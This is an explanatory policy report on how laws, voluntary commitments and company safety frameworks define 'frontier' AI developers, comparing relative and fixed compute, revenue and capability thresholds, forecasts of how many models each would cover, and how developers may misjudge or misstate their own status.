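# Defining frontier status in AI safety frameworks when developers misjudge their own position

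## What frontier status decides and how a developer can get it wrong

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds such models. Lawmakers, governments and the companies themselves give frontier developers special duties. A developer has frontier status if a law, policy or commitment treats it as a frontier developer. It may then have to publish its risk assessments, report accidents to a public office or hold back a model it could otherwise release. A developer without that status usually has to do none of this. Most of these schemes leave the developer to judge first whether it is a frontier developer, and it can judge wrongly.

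In December 2026 the strongest publicly released models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. People disagree about which other developers belong in that group. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the American think tank Third Way, listed seven frontier models in May 2026, one each from those three developers, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Newer models have since replaced most of them.

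Many of the duties concern a safety framework, a document in which a developer explains how it will control the severe risks of its models. A framework usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to give serious help to someone with an undergraduate science degree who wants to make a biological weapon. Once a model reaches a threshold, the framework calls for stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. These frameworks remain mostly voluntary, though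 a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law.

### Who has duties, and how strict they are

Frontier status serves two purposes. The more familiar one is to decide who has duties at all, and a rule that does this is a coverage rule. California's Senate Bill 53, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, contains one. Under the text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), every "frontier developer" must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. A "large frontier developer" must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. By default,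 it must also send the state summaries of any risk assessments of its internal use of frontier models every three months. This last duty covers internal models, which a developer uses but has not released to the public.

A developer outside these definitions has none of those duties, even if its model turns out to be dangerous. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually pose significant catastrophic risk and may then need separate legislation.

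Frontier status also determines how demanding a developer's duties are once the developer accepts that it has them. This happens in a competitor-conditional commitment, a promise whose content depends on what rival developers have built or what safeguards they use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as its current framework on December 2, 2026, includes a promise to delay AI development and deployment as needed while the company has clear evidence of a lead in highly capable models. The promise lapses if the company comes to believe it no longer has that lead.

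A mistake about status therefore has different consequences in the two cases. Under the California law, status determines whether the public and the state get reports, and whether a developer must have a framework and follow it. Under the Anthropic promise, status can determine whether the company builds its next model now or waits. Anthropic's condition is also narrower, because only one company can be clearly ahead of all the others, while several can be at the frontier at once.

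### What a developer has to know

Rule-writers can define frontier status in two ways. A relative definition compares a model or developer with others that exist at the time. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which sixteen organisations accepted at the summit in May 2024, defines frontier AI this way, as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". An absolute threshold stays fixed regardless of what other developers do. SB 53 sets its main threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model, and identifies large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

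A developer can use its own records, often early, to check whether it meets an absolute threshold of compute or money. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that a company can estimate training compute before the training run starts, and so can predict whether the rule will apply. A developer can still make mistakes, because the California count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold, but a developer that counted only the original run would think it was under. An auditor with access to the developer's records could find this bookkeeping error.

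Compute is easy to measure, but some other absolute thresholds are harder to check. A threshold defined by a dangerous capability also concerns only the developer's own model, but the developer has to find out what the model can do, and tests may miss the capability.

Under a relative definition, a developer has to know how capable its own model is, as it would with a capability threshold, and also how capable everyone else's models are. It can test the models its rivals sell, but not the ones they keep internal. Suppose a company finishes a model in March that beats everything on the market. If two competitors are already using better models internally, the company is wrong to think it leads, even though all its measurements were correct. If a rival then releases a much stronger model in June, the March model may no longer count as frontier, even though it is as dangerous as it was before.

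The promises in the Seoul commitments apply only to models that are frontier in the relative sense. The text therefore requires nothing of a signatory whose best model trails the leaders until it catches up. The UK government had added more organisations to the list of signatories by February 2025, but the commitments name no body to decide which signatories have a frontier model, so each decides for itself.

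Some rules mix the two approaches. California's threshold is fixed, but from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions so that they still pick out models and developers at the frontier. It must consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law would apply, and whether outsiders could verify this. Any change then needs the legislature's approval, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. Under this arrangement, a public agency compares models with one another once a year, so a developer only has to check its own figures against the threshold.

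A different failure is still possible. The definition can be out of date, so that it no longer separates the most advanced models from the rest, even when the developer's self-assessment (its judgement of whether it meets the definition) is correct.

### The possible errors

A developer overclaims when it says it is at the frontier but isn't, and underclaims when it is at the frontier but says it isn't. The table shows both errors for each of the two things frontier status decides. In the right-hand column, "at the frontier" has to mean clearly in the lead, because the promise in that column depends on the developer having a clear lead.

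| The developer's true position and its belief | Under a coverage rule | Under a commitment that binds only the leader |
|---|---|---|
| At the frontier, and believes it is | It carries out the duties that the rule-makers intended for it | It delays, or strengthens its safeguards, while it has time in hand |
| At the frontier, but believes it is not (underclaiming) | An advanced model goes out without the required reports or framework, and the developer risks a penalty | The leader presses on, and the delay it promised never happens |
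| Not at the frontier, but believes it is (overclaiming) | The developer pays for compliance it does not owe | It holds back while a rival that is level or ahead carries on |
| Not at the frontier, and believes it is not | It has no special duties, as the rule-makers intended | The promise to delay does not apply |

Under a coverage rule, underclaiming mostly hurts the public, which loses information and protection, though the developer faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation in California if someone finds out. Overclaiming mostly hurts the developer. It has some downside for society too, since the California legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but an unnecessary safety report is a fairly mild harm. If these were the only stakes, a cautious regulator would prefer developers to err towards claiming the status.

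It is harder to say which error is worse under a leader-only commitment. Underclaiming removes the delay in the one situation where the developer had agreed that it could wait, while overclaiming produces a delay that may achieve little. Anthropic argues that a pause could even make the world less safe if other developers move ahead with weak protections, because the least careful companies would then set the pace. This argument depends on how careful the others are, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in not stopping. If the rival that moves ahead has equally good safeguards, a mistaken pause weakens the developer's market position but does little harm to anyone else.

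The wording of a promise also makes one kind of error more likely. Anthropic's commitment applies when the company has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. A developer in real doubt lacks that evidence, so the commitment doesn't bind it, and a leader that is unsure of its lead will tend to end up in the underclaiming row. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but that is a statement of intention and is weaker than the commitment.

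### Honest error and strategic misstatement

A developer can land in either of the wrong rows by accident, sometimes because the definition is unclear. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that when a law's scope is uncertain, some companies comply more than they need to out of caution, and others unintentionally comply too little and face punishment for it. In other cases, the developer understands the definition but lacks the facts to apply it.

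Anthropic experienced something close to the second case in autumn 2026, over a threshold in its own framework. The company treats the threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes in substantial part from automating AI research. The newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the wording through three securities filings. On October 26, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had happened to it before. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written in a document on its newest model that the model did not meet the threshold and that this assessment was uncertain.

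METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report and calculated that its figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, against a threshold of 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. A speed-up is hard to confirm as it happens, partly because benchmark results show faster progress only after the research behind it is done.

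The episode is only indirect evidence about rank, because the question was about Anthropic's own pace. But the company had all the data and was still unsure for months. To know its rank, it would also need the same sort of data from its competitors, which it doesn't have.

Strategic misstatement occurs when a developer knowingly gives the wrong answer about its frontier status. The obvious motive is to deny that status and escape the duties, but a developer can also have motives to claim it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes as Anthropic's chief executive that his strategy of drawing other companies towards safer practices works better for the leading company, because it has more influence over the others. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. A company that thinks this way has a reason to want to look like the leader, whether or not it is one.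 Nothing in the essay suggests that Anthropic has misstated its position.

Clearer definitions and better information about rivals would help a developer that honestly misjudges its position. A regulator needs a way to check claims, or a penalty for false ones, to deal with a developer that knowingly misstates its position. SB 53 makes roughly this distinction for statements about risk. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. This exception covers statements about risk and about compliance with the developer's framework, but not a failure to publish because the developer wrongly concluded that the law did not apply to it.

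In practice, outsiders will often be unable to tell a sincere misjudgment from a self-serving one, and the same judgment can be both. A company might compare itself with its rivals on whichever benchmark gives the convenient result and sincerely believe what it finds, and a relative definition leaves plenty of room for that. When Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, it did not publish enough of its forecasts for readers to judge the basis for the announcement. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not share because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic explained that the redactions protected information that could accelerate other developers, which may well be true, but a developer with something to hide could give the same explanation.

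The best way to define frontier status depends heavily on whether developers can know their rank. If they can judge it with tolerable accuracy, relative definitions and promises that bind only leaders can work roughly as written. Otherwise, there is a strong case for a fixed threshold, even though it will become outdated. People also disagree about what developers gain by claiming or denying frontier status, and a rule that relies on self-assessment is weakest where a developer would benefit from a false answer. Approaches also differ on who should decide. The Seoul signatories judge for themselves, while Sexton would give the US federal government the authority to define frontier capabilities. Anthropic assesses its own lead for now, but writes that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers must provide risk analyses.

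## The case for defining the frontier by comparison with the best models

The Biden administration first used a threshold of 10^26 operations in an executive order of October 2023, when no model on the market had needed that much training compute. xAI's Grok-3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, forecasts that over 200 models will have done so by 2030. Laws in California, New York and Illinois now use the same threshold, as does a draft federal bill. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026) argues that a threshold meant for a handful of exceptional models will soon cover hundreds of ordinary ones. It recommends that Congress order a definition that changes with the technology.

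A fixed compute threshold can also miss models it should cover. Developers are finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute, and Epoch AI cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. If it falls by a factor of three, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years, and a threshold of 10^26 would no longer cover it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an industry paper, concludes that compute is at best a first filter, because it can miss small models with harmful abilities and flag too many large harmless ones for evaluation. A definition that compares models' abilities avoids this problem because it applies regardless of how a developer reached a given level.

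Another reason to single out the leading models is that they are new. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI developers, argues that this is why people understand the risks of the most capable systems least well. Developers can't reliably predict a frontier model's abilities before they build it, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* adds that they may not discover all of them immediately afterwards. A model that millions of people have used for two years has been tested in public far longer than a new one. Auditors can then apply what they learn from the leading systems to weaker models that later pose the same risks.

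Much recent policy writing uses "frontier" in this comparative sense. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reserves the term for models at or near the state of the art, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no compute threshold because the boundary moves. But *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed definition, and the comparative definitions differ considerably in wording.

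### What each wording compares with

In July 2023 several AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and openness. Where a commitment mentions particular models, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) applies it only to generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its example is a model more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. A new model that only equalled GPT-4 was therefore outside the scope, as CNAS (2023), an American think tank, pointed out at the time.

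The word "current" allows two readings, and nothing in the text settles which is right. If it refers to July 2023, the commitments set a fixed threshold at about the level of GPT-4, which many models have since passed. If it refers to the time of each release, the commitments cover only models more capable than any that already exist, and a company in second place could release its next model without the promised testing.

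The Seoul commitments of May 2024 lowered the bar by requiring a model only to match the most advanced ones. AGORA's copy of the text also isn't restricted to released models. But it doesn't specify how many models count as "the most advanced", or on which tests a model must match them. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the signatories included OpenAI and Google but also IBM, Naver and Samsung Electronics. A company slightly behind the leaders could decide that the definition does or doesn't apply to it, depending on whether it takes "the most advanced" to mean the top two or the top ten.

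The EU AI Act uses almost the same wording. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that equal or surpass the ones "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The Act treats a model with such capabilities as presenting systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. The word "recorded" suggests a comparison with documented results, though the definition names no tests. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, but the developer can contest this presumption.

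In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) worked out how a regulator might apply Article 3(64). They took the results of more than 30 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (hard science questions), MATH-level-5 (mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the test weights that best account for the differences between models. A model's score is the weighted sum of its four results, written as fractions, minus 5.25. The weights are 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval.

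The threshold is the score of a reference model at the category's border. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example, which gives a threshold of 0.99. A model with results of 70%, 50%, 60% and 90% would score about 1.37 and fall inside the category. If the regulator later chose a reference model with a score of 1.5, the same model would fall outside it. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend revising the benchmarks and the threshold every six months.

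The formula makes the comparison repeatable, but it doesn't set a cutoff for "the most advanced". The paper leaves the choice of reference model to the enforcement authority, on legal, policy and risk grounds. This is probably unavoidable, because models lie along a range of ability and someone has to choose the cutoff.

A definition can set a limit on how far a model may lag behind the leader in time. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by its member companies, does this in *Our mission* to decide which companies may join. It counts a general-purpose model as frontier if the model outperforms all others that have been "widely deployed for at least 12 months", on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities. The Forum made this definition broader than the current state of the art to include more companies that could contribute to its work. The Forum also asks applicants,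 on its *Membership* page, for evidence that they have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.

Brundage and colleagues set a similar limit for audits. They include general-purpose models and systems that are at most a year behind the state of the art across a broad set of general benchmarks. A system here is a model together with the software and tools around it. They see including systems as the main difference from the Forum's definition. The comparison models may also differ, because the Forum counts only widely deployed ones and the audit proposal has no such restriction.

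### How many models each kind of rule would capture

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the effect of fixed compute thresholds and of thresholds that move with the largest training run. They started from the world's total compute for AI and assumed median growth of about 4.1 times a year. They assigned 40% of that compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They assumed the largest run takes between 5% and 50% of the training compute, and spread the rest over smaller models in the pattern of 2017 to 2023. They ran the forecast 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities to get a range of outcomes.

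The median forecast is that 165 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306), and 81 will exceed 10^26 FLOP (45 to 148). A threshold that moves with the largest training run, covering models that used at least a tenth of its compute, captures a median of 14 to 16 new models a year.

It would be misleading to set 81 against 15, because the first number is a running total and the second is for a single year. Subtracting each year's median total from the next gives a rough figure for new models above the fixed line, and a fairer comparison:

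| Median forecast | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total above 10^26 by the end of the year | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| New models above 10^26 in the year | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| New models with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The relative rule covers more new models than the fixed rule at first, about the same number in 2026, and fewer than half as many by 2028. Over the four years, it covers about 60 models, compared with 81 under the fixed rule. The trend supports the claim that relative definitions keep the group small, but much of the advantage depends on removing older models from the group. If the duties applied to every model for life, the relative rule would also produce a long list.

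The forecast for the relative rule is also uncertain, although its medians are steady. Its 90% interval for 2028 runs from 7 to 35 models. Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and the real counts all fell within their intervals, but they had fitted the method to data that included those years. The real number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run went from 7 in 2020 to 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023, so a regulator should expect the size of the group to vary from year to year.

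Epoch AI used a different method. It projected the size of the largest run from investment, chip prices and training time, then assumed that other models would be distributed below it as they have been in the past. Its median forecast for models above 10^26 is about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 if investment stalls and 528 if it booms and spreads across many developers. For models above a tenth of the largest run, the 2030 median is 11, with extremes of 3 and 56. These last numbers are assumptions that Epoch AI based on past trends and its own judgement, so they only weakly support Kumar and Manning's result. Both forecasts also rely on the same Epoch AI database. The figure of 56 suggests that a relative rule will also cover many models if many developers can afford runs close to the largest.

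The most recent detailed count is Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which runs to about mid-2025. It includes 33 models, and another 22 may belong on it. Only Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, have estimates above 10^26. Kumar and Manning's forecast intervals for the end of 2025 were 32 to 64 models above 10^25 and 3 to 11 above 10^26. With half a year to go, the first count was just inside its range and the second was one short. The list is too old to test the forecasts for 2026, and counting has become harder because leading developers publish fewer details of their training.

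The list does show how a relative rule would have worked at that moment. A threshold set at a tenth of Grok-3's compute, or 4.6 × 10^25, would have covered six of the 25 models with a numerical estimate, including Grok-3 itself and one still in training. The EU line covered all 33 models, and the 10^26 line covered two. But because compute is an imperfect measure of ability, the relative rule would have included Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from 2023, and left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer and stronger model that used less compute.

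### A developer nine months behind

Suppose a developer releases a model that performs as well as the leader's best model did nine months ago. The leader had improved its best model in the three months before that, and has since released a better one. The developer trained its model with a fifth of the compute used in the largest training run to date.

| Rule | What the model must beat or match | Result |
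|---|---|---|
| More powerful than any released model (July 2023, if "current" moves) | The best model on the market | Out |
| Matches or exceeds the most advanced models (Seoul, Article 3(64)) | A leading group of unstated size | Out if the group is today's leader alone, in if it reaches back nine months |
| Outperforms all models in wide use for 12 months | The best model of a year ago | In |
| At most a year behind the state of the art | The state of the art a year ago | In |
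| Within one order of magnitude of the largest run | A tenth of its compute | In |
| Within half an order of magnitude of the largest run | About a third of its compute | Out |

The last row is another cutoff that Kumar and Manning tested, with a median of 6 to 8 new models a year. This developer's status under fixed thresholds also depends on the size of the largest run. If that run is the size of Grok-3's, a fifth of it is 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's presumption and just below California's threshold. If it is 10^27 FLOP, a fifth is above both.

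The wordings also differ in how much error they tolerate. Under a one-year rule, this developer could misjudge its distance from the leader by almost three months and still get the right answer. Under a rule that requires it to match the leader, any small error near the top changes the result. The compute rules tolerate less error than they appear to, because the developer has to estimate a rival's training compute. When Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores, it is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That much error could make the developer's share look like 9% or 44% instead of 20%. At 9% it would wrongly conclude that it was outside the one-order-of-magnitude rule, and at 44% that it was inside the narrower one.

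A relative definition that allows a generous lag behind the leader is better for deciding who has duties than one that requires developers to match the leader. It covers more developers, but it depends much less on their exact rank.

### What happens when the frontier moves

A model can lose frontier status without becoming any safer. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that some models will drop out each time the threshold rises. Defenders of relative definitions can answer that the special duties are meant for unfamiliar risks, and that people have had a chance to learn what a model does by the time it drops out. This answer is reasonable for risks that show up in ordinary use, but much weaker for dangers that testers have already found, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after a better model comes out. As Kumar and Manning note, the choice between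 the two kinds of compute threshold depends partly on whether risk comes from a model's absolute scale or from its position relative to the frontier.

Lawmakers could deal with this by fixing a model's status at one date. Kumar and Manning sketch a rule under which a regulator notes the largest existing model and then covers every model trained in the next three months that is at least a tenth as large. The duties could continue to apply to those models afterwards, but this would produce the longer list described above. Lawmakers could also compare new models with a fixed past level of performance. An early version of California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor later vetoed, covered models that used enough compute to be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations did in 2024. As *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains, this would have covered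 later models that reached the same level with less compute. But a fixed comparison is effectively an absolute threshold. No model would drop out when better ones arrived, so the covered group would keep growing.

The pace of progress also affects which models are in the group, and the wording of the rule determines whether faster progress widens or narrows it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown would leave very few systems within their one-year limit. If the best score on a test rises from 60 to 62 in a year, a model needs 60 to qualify, which is close to the top. If the best score rises from 60 to 90, a model with 60 still qualifies although the leader is far ahead. A burst of progress therefore widens the group under a time-based rule but narrows it under a rule based on distance from the leader. Grok-3 used about 12 times the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4o,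 so its release would have immediately pushed GPT-4o out of a group limited to models within a factor of ten of the leader's compute.

Brundage and colleagues respond that any such limit must be easy to change, and they suggest that expert regulators could quickly exempt systems that don't need an audit. Exemptions would help when a burst brings in too many models, but when a slowdown or a single leap leaves out too many, the regulator would need the power to add models.

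The Forum compares models only with "widely deployed" ones, which may exclude the best model in the world if it is internal. The restriction applies only to the models that set the standard, so an internal model can still qualify as frontier. Leaving internal models out of the comparison also lowers the standard, so more developers qualify, and they can check their position against products they are able to test. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January, keeps it internal until July, and a rival equals it the following April. The rival is 15 months behind by completion date but only nine months behind by release date, and it counts as frontier under the Forum's test. Including such a rival is a fairly safe mistake for a coverage rule, but leaving out internal models is a serious one for a promise that binds only the leader, since it can hide a rival that is ahead.

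General comparisons also miss specialised models. A system trained on biological data might score badly on general benchmarks and still be dangerous, and Brundage and colleagues concede that their definition excludes such a system. They suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks, so that a system meeting any one of them would be covered. The Forum's option to use high-risk capability tests only partly helps, because its definition still requires a general-purpose model.

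Only one of the five wordings, Article 3(64), is law, and the EU pairs it with a fixed compute figure. The others come from voluntary commitments, a membership rule and a proposal for audits. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the frontier by capability, but they note that regulators more often choose compute, revenue or spending, partly because those measures are easier to administer.

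## The case for fixed thresholds of compute, money or capability

Fixed thresholds are attractive mainly because a developer can apply them using its own records and an auditor can repeat the calculation. A competitor's new release can't suddenly change whether the developer counts as frontier.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, makes the fullest case for using training compute. More compute generally produces a more capable model, and nobody can train a model without it. Developers can estimate it before training begins because they choose the model's size and the amount of data beforehand. Afterwards, an outsider can check the figure against the records of cloud providers, which already bill customers by the chip-hour. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold mostly picks out companies that can afford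 to comply. The article describes compute as an imprecise guide to danger and recommends using it as a filter to select models for closer examination.

A developer benefits from knowing early whether it has frontier status, because it needs some protections, such as security against theft, while it is still training the model. If its status depends on test results, it finds out too late. Under SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, a company can become a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model for which it "intends to use" enough compute.

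### The thresholds in force and in draft

Three American states use the same two numbers, and a federal draft adds a third. The EU sets its compute threshold ten times lower.

| Rule | Status | Who has frontier duties | Who has heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | As in California | As in California |
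| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | As in California | As in California |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | As in California, but only with revenue above $50 million | Those with revenue above $500 million |
| EU AI Act | In force | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations, unless they successfully contest it | No revenue tier |

New York's RAISE Act originally applied to models that needed both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Lawmakers then replaced this test with California's definitions, and the governor signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's definitions also match California's, according to Davis Wright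 Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The duties attached to these definitions differ. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. It must renew the statement at least every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The regulator can then see which companies have assessed themselves as covered and ask why another has not filed. Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), but only from 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

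The federal draft would also require audits by government-licensed organisations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the draft would stop states, for three years, from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI model development. The draft's definitions would then largely replace those of the states. The two sponsors released the draft to collect comments before introducing a bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

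A revenue threshold is easy to check, but it takes effect late. California uses revenue from the previous calendar year, including that of affiliated companies. A developer that earns $300 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 has only the basic duties throughout 2027 and becomes a large frontier developer in January 2028. That is a long delay in an industry where a company can release several new models in a year.

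Lawmakers can also set separate fixed thresholds for specialised models, which general comparisons of ability tend to miss. The Biden administration's 2023 order, which President Trump later revoked, set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. However, regulators may struggle to verify how much of a model's data was biological, and some dangerous specialised models may need too little compute for any practical threshold to catch them.

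### How SB 53 became narrower

The final version of SB 53 covers less than earlier drafts did. A September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes lawmakers made to meet opponents' concerns. Three of the changes affected who has duties under the bill. Lawmakers raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and removed models below the compute threshold. They also took away the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, and a state department now only recommends changes to it.

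Other amendments lightened the duties. Lawmakers dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. They also added the exception for false statements that a developer makes reasonably and in good faith.

A developer with $300 million in revenue would have needed a safety framework under the earlier threshold but doesn't need one under the final law, even though neither its models nor their risks changed. The compute figure is also partly a matter of convenience. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) observe in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research identifies 10^26 operations as the point where models become likely to cause catastrophe. Supporters of the vetoed SB 1047 chose the number to capture the generation of models after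 GPT-4. A fixed threshold can be clear and easy to check without being closely tied to danger.

### A model on either side of 10^26

Engineers use a simple approximation for the compute that goes into a language model's main training run, which they call pretraining:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Some models use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, and the formula counts only those active ones. Tokens are the words and fragments of words that the model learns from. The formula multiplies by 6 because training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

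Take a model with 5 × 10^11 active parameters and 3 × 10^13 training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

A developer might first train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, which is 10% below the American threshold of 10^26. The developer then trains the model further, for example with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. If this later training uses 15% as much compute as the first stage, the total is 1.035 × 10^26 operations, which puts the model over the threshold.

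Ball and Ramakrishnan recall that when lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, the standard view was that pretraining took about 99% of total training compute. On that assumption, the example totals about 9.1 × 10^25. By mid-2025, industry observers thought that later training took 10% to 20% of the total. At 10%, the example totals exactly 10^26, which the laws don't cover because they apply only to models above that figure. At 20%, it totals 1.125 × 10^26 and is covered. A model's status can therefore change because developers do more training after pretraining, even if the pretraining stays the same.

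New York counts later training just as California does, but neither definition mentions some other activities that use a great deal of compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles for deciding what to include:

- Count everything the developer spends on the project, including failed runs, discarded versions and the creation of training data.
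- Leave out models and data that others have already made freely available.
- Leave out work that only reduces risks to society and doesn't make the model more capable.
- Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are out of reach.
- Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
- Let cost and compute each trigger duties separately.
- Update the thresholds and counting rules regularly.

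The example shows the effect of these choices. Suppose 4 × 10^24 operations of the later training were used only to teach the model to refuse criminal requests. Suppose also the developer used another model of the same size to write 5 × 10^12 tokens of training data. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 5 × 10^24 operations.

| What the developer counts | Total operations | Above 10^26? |
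|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.900 × 10^26 | No |
| Pretraining and all later training | 1.035 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The same, without the safety training | 0.995 × 10^26 | No |
| The same, without the safety training but with the generated data | 1.045 × 10^26 | Yes |

The EU counts the compute used to generate training data, while California's definition doesn't mention it. Casper and colleagues would exclude safety training from the count so that developers don't cut back on it to stay under the threshold. The aim is sensible, but developers and regulators could then disagree about which training only reduces risk, and a developer near the threshold would want to exempt as much as possible. Casper and colleagues would therefore make developers justify each exemption in their report.

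It is also unclear how California's law treats models trained by other companies. Its definition of a frontier model includes the original training run without specifying who must have done it, while its definition of a frontier developer refers to compute the company itself has used or intends to use. A company that downloads a free model above the threshold and fine-tunes it slightly might therefore be working with a frontier model without being a frontier developer. This would match the principle of leaving out free resources. Casper and colleagues would make an exception for a developer's own recent releases, because the developer could otherwise publish a half-finished model and count only the compute it used afterwards.

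These disputes matter little for developers well above the threshold. The totals in the table differ by only 16%, and a model that takes 5 × 10^26 operations is over the threshold on any of these counts. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that the compute behind leading models grew four- to fivefold each year up to 2024. At that rate, compute grows by 16% in about five weeks. A developer close to the threshold, though, can change its status by training slightly less. If the developer in the example used 4% less pretraining data and the later training shrank in proportion, the second total would fall to 0.994 × 10^26, probably with very little effect on the model's ability.

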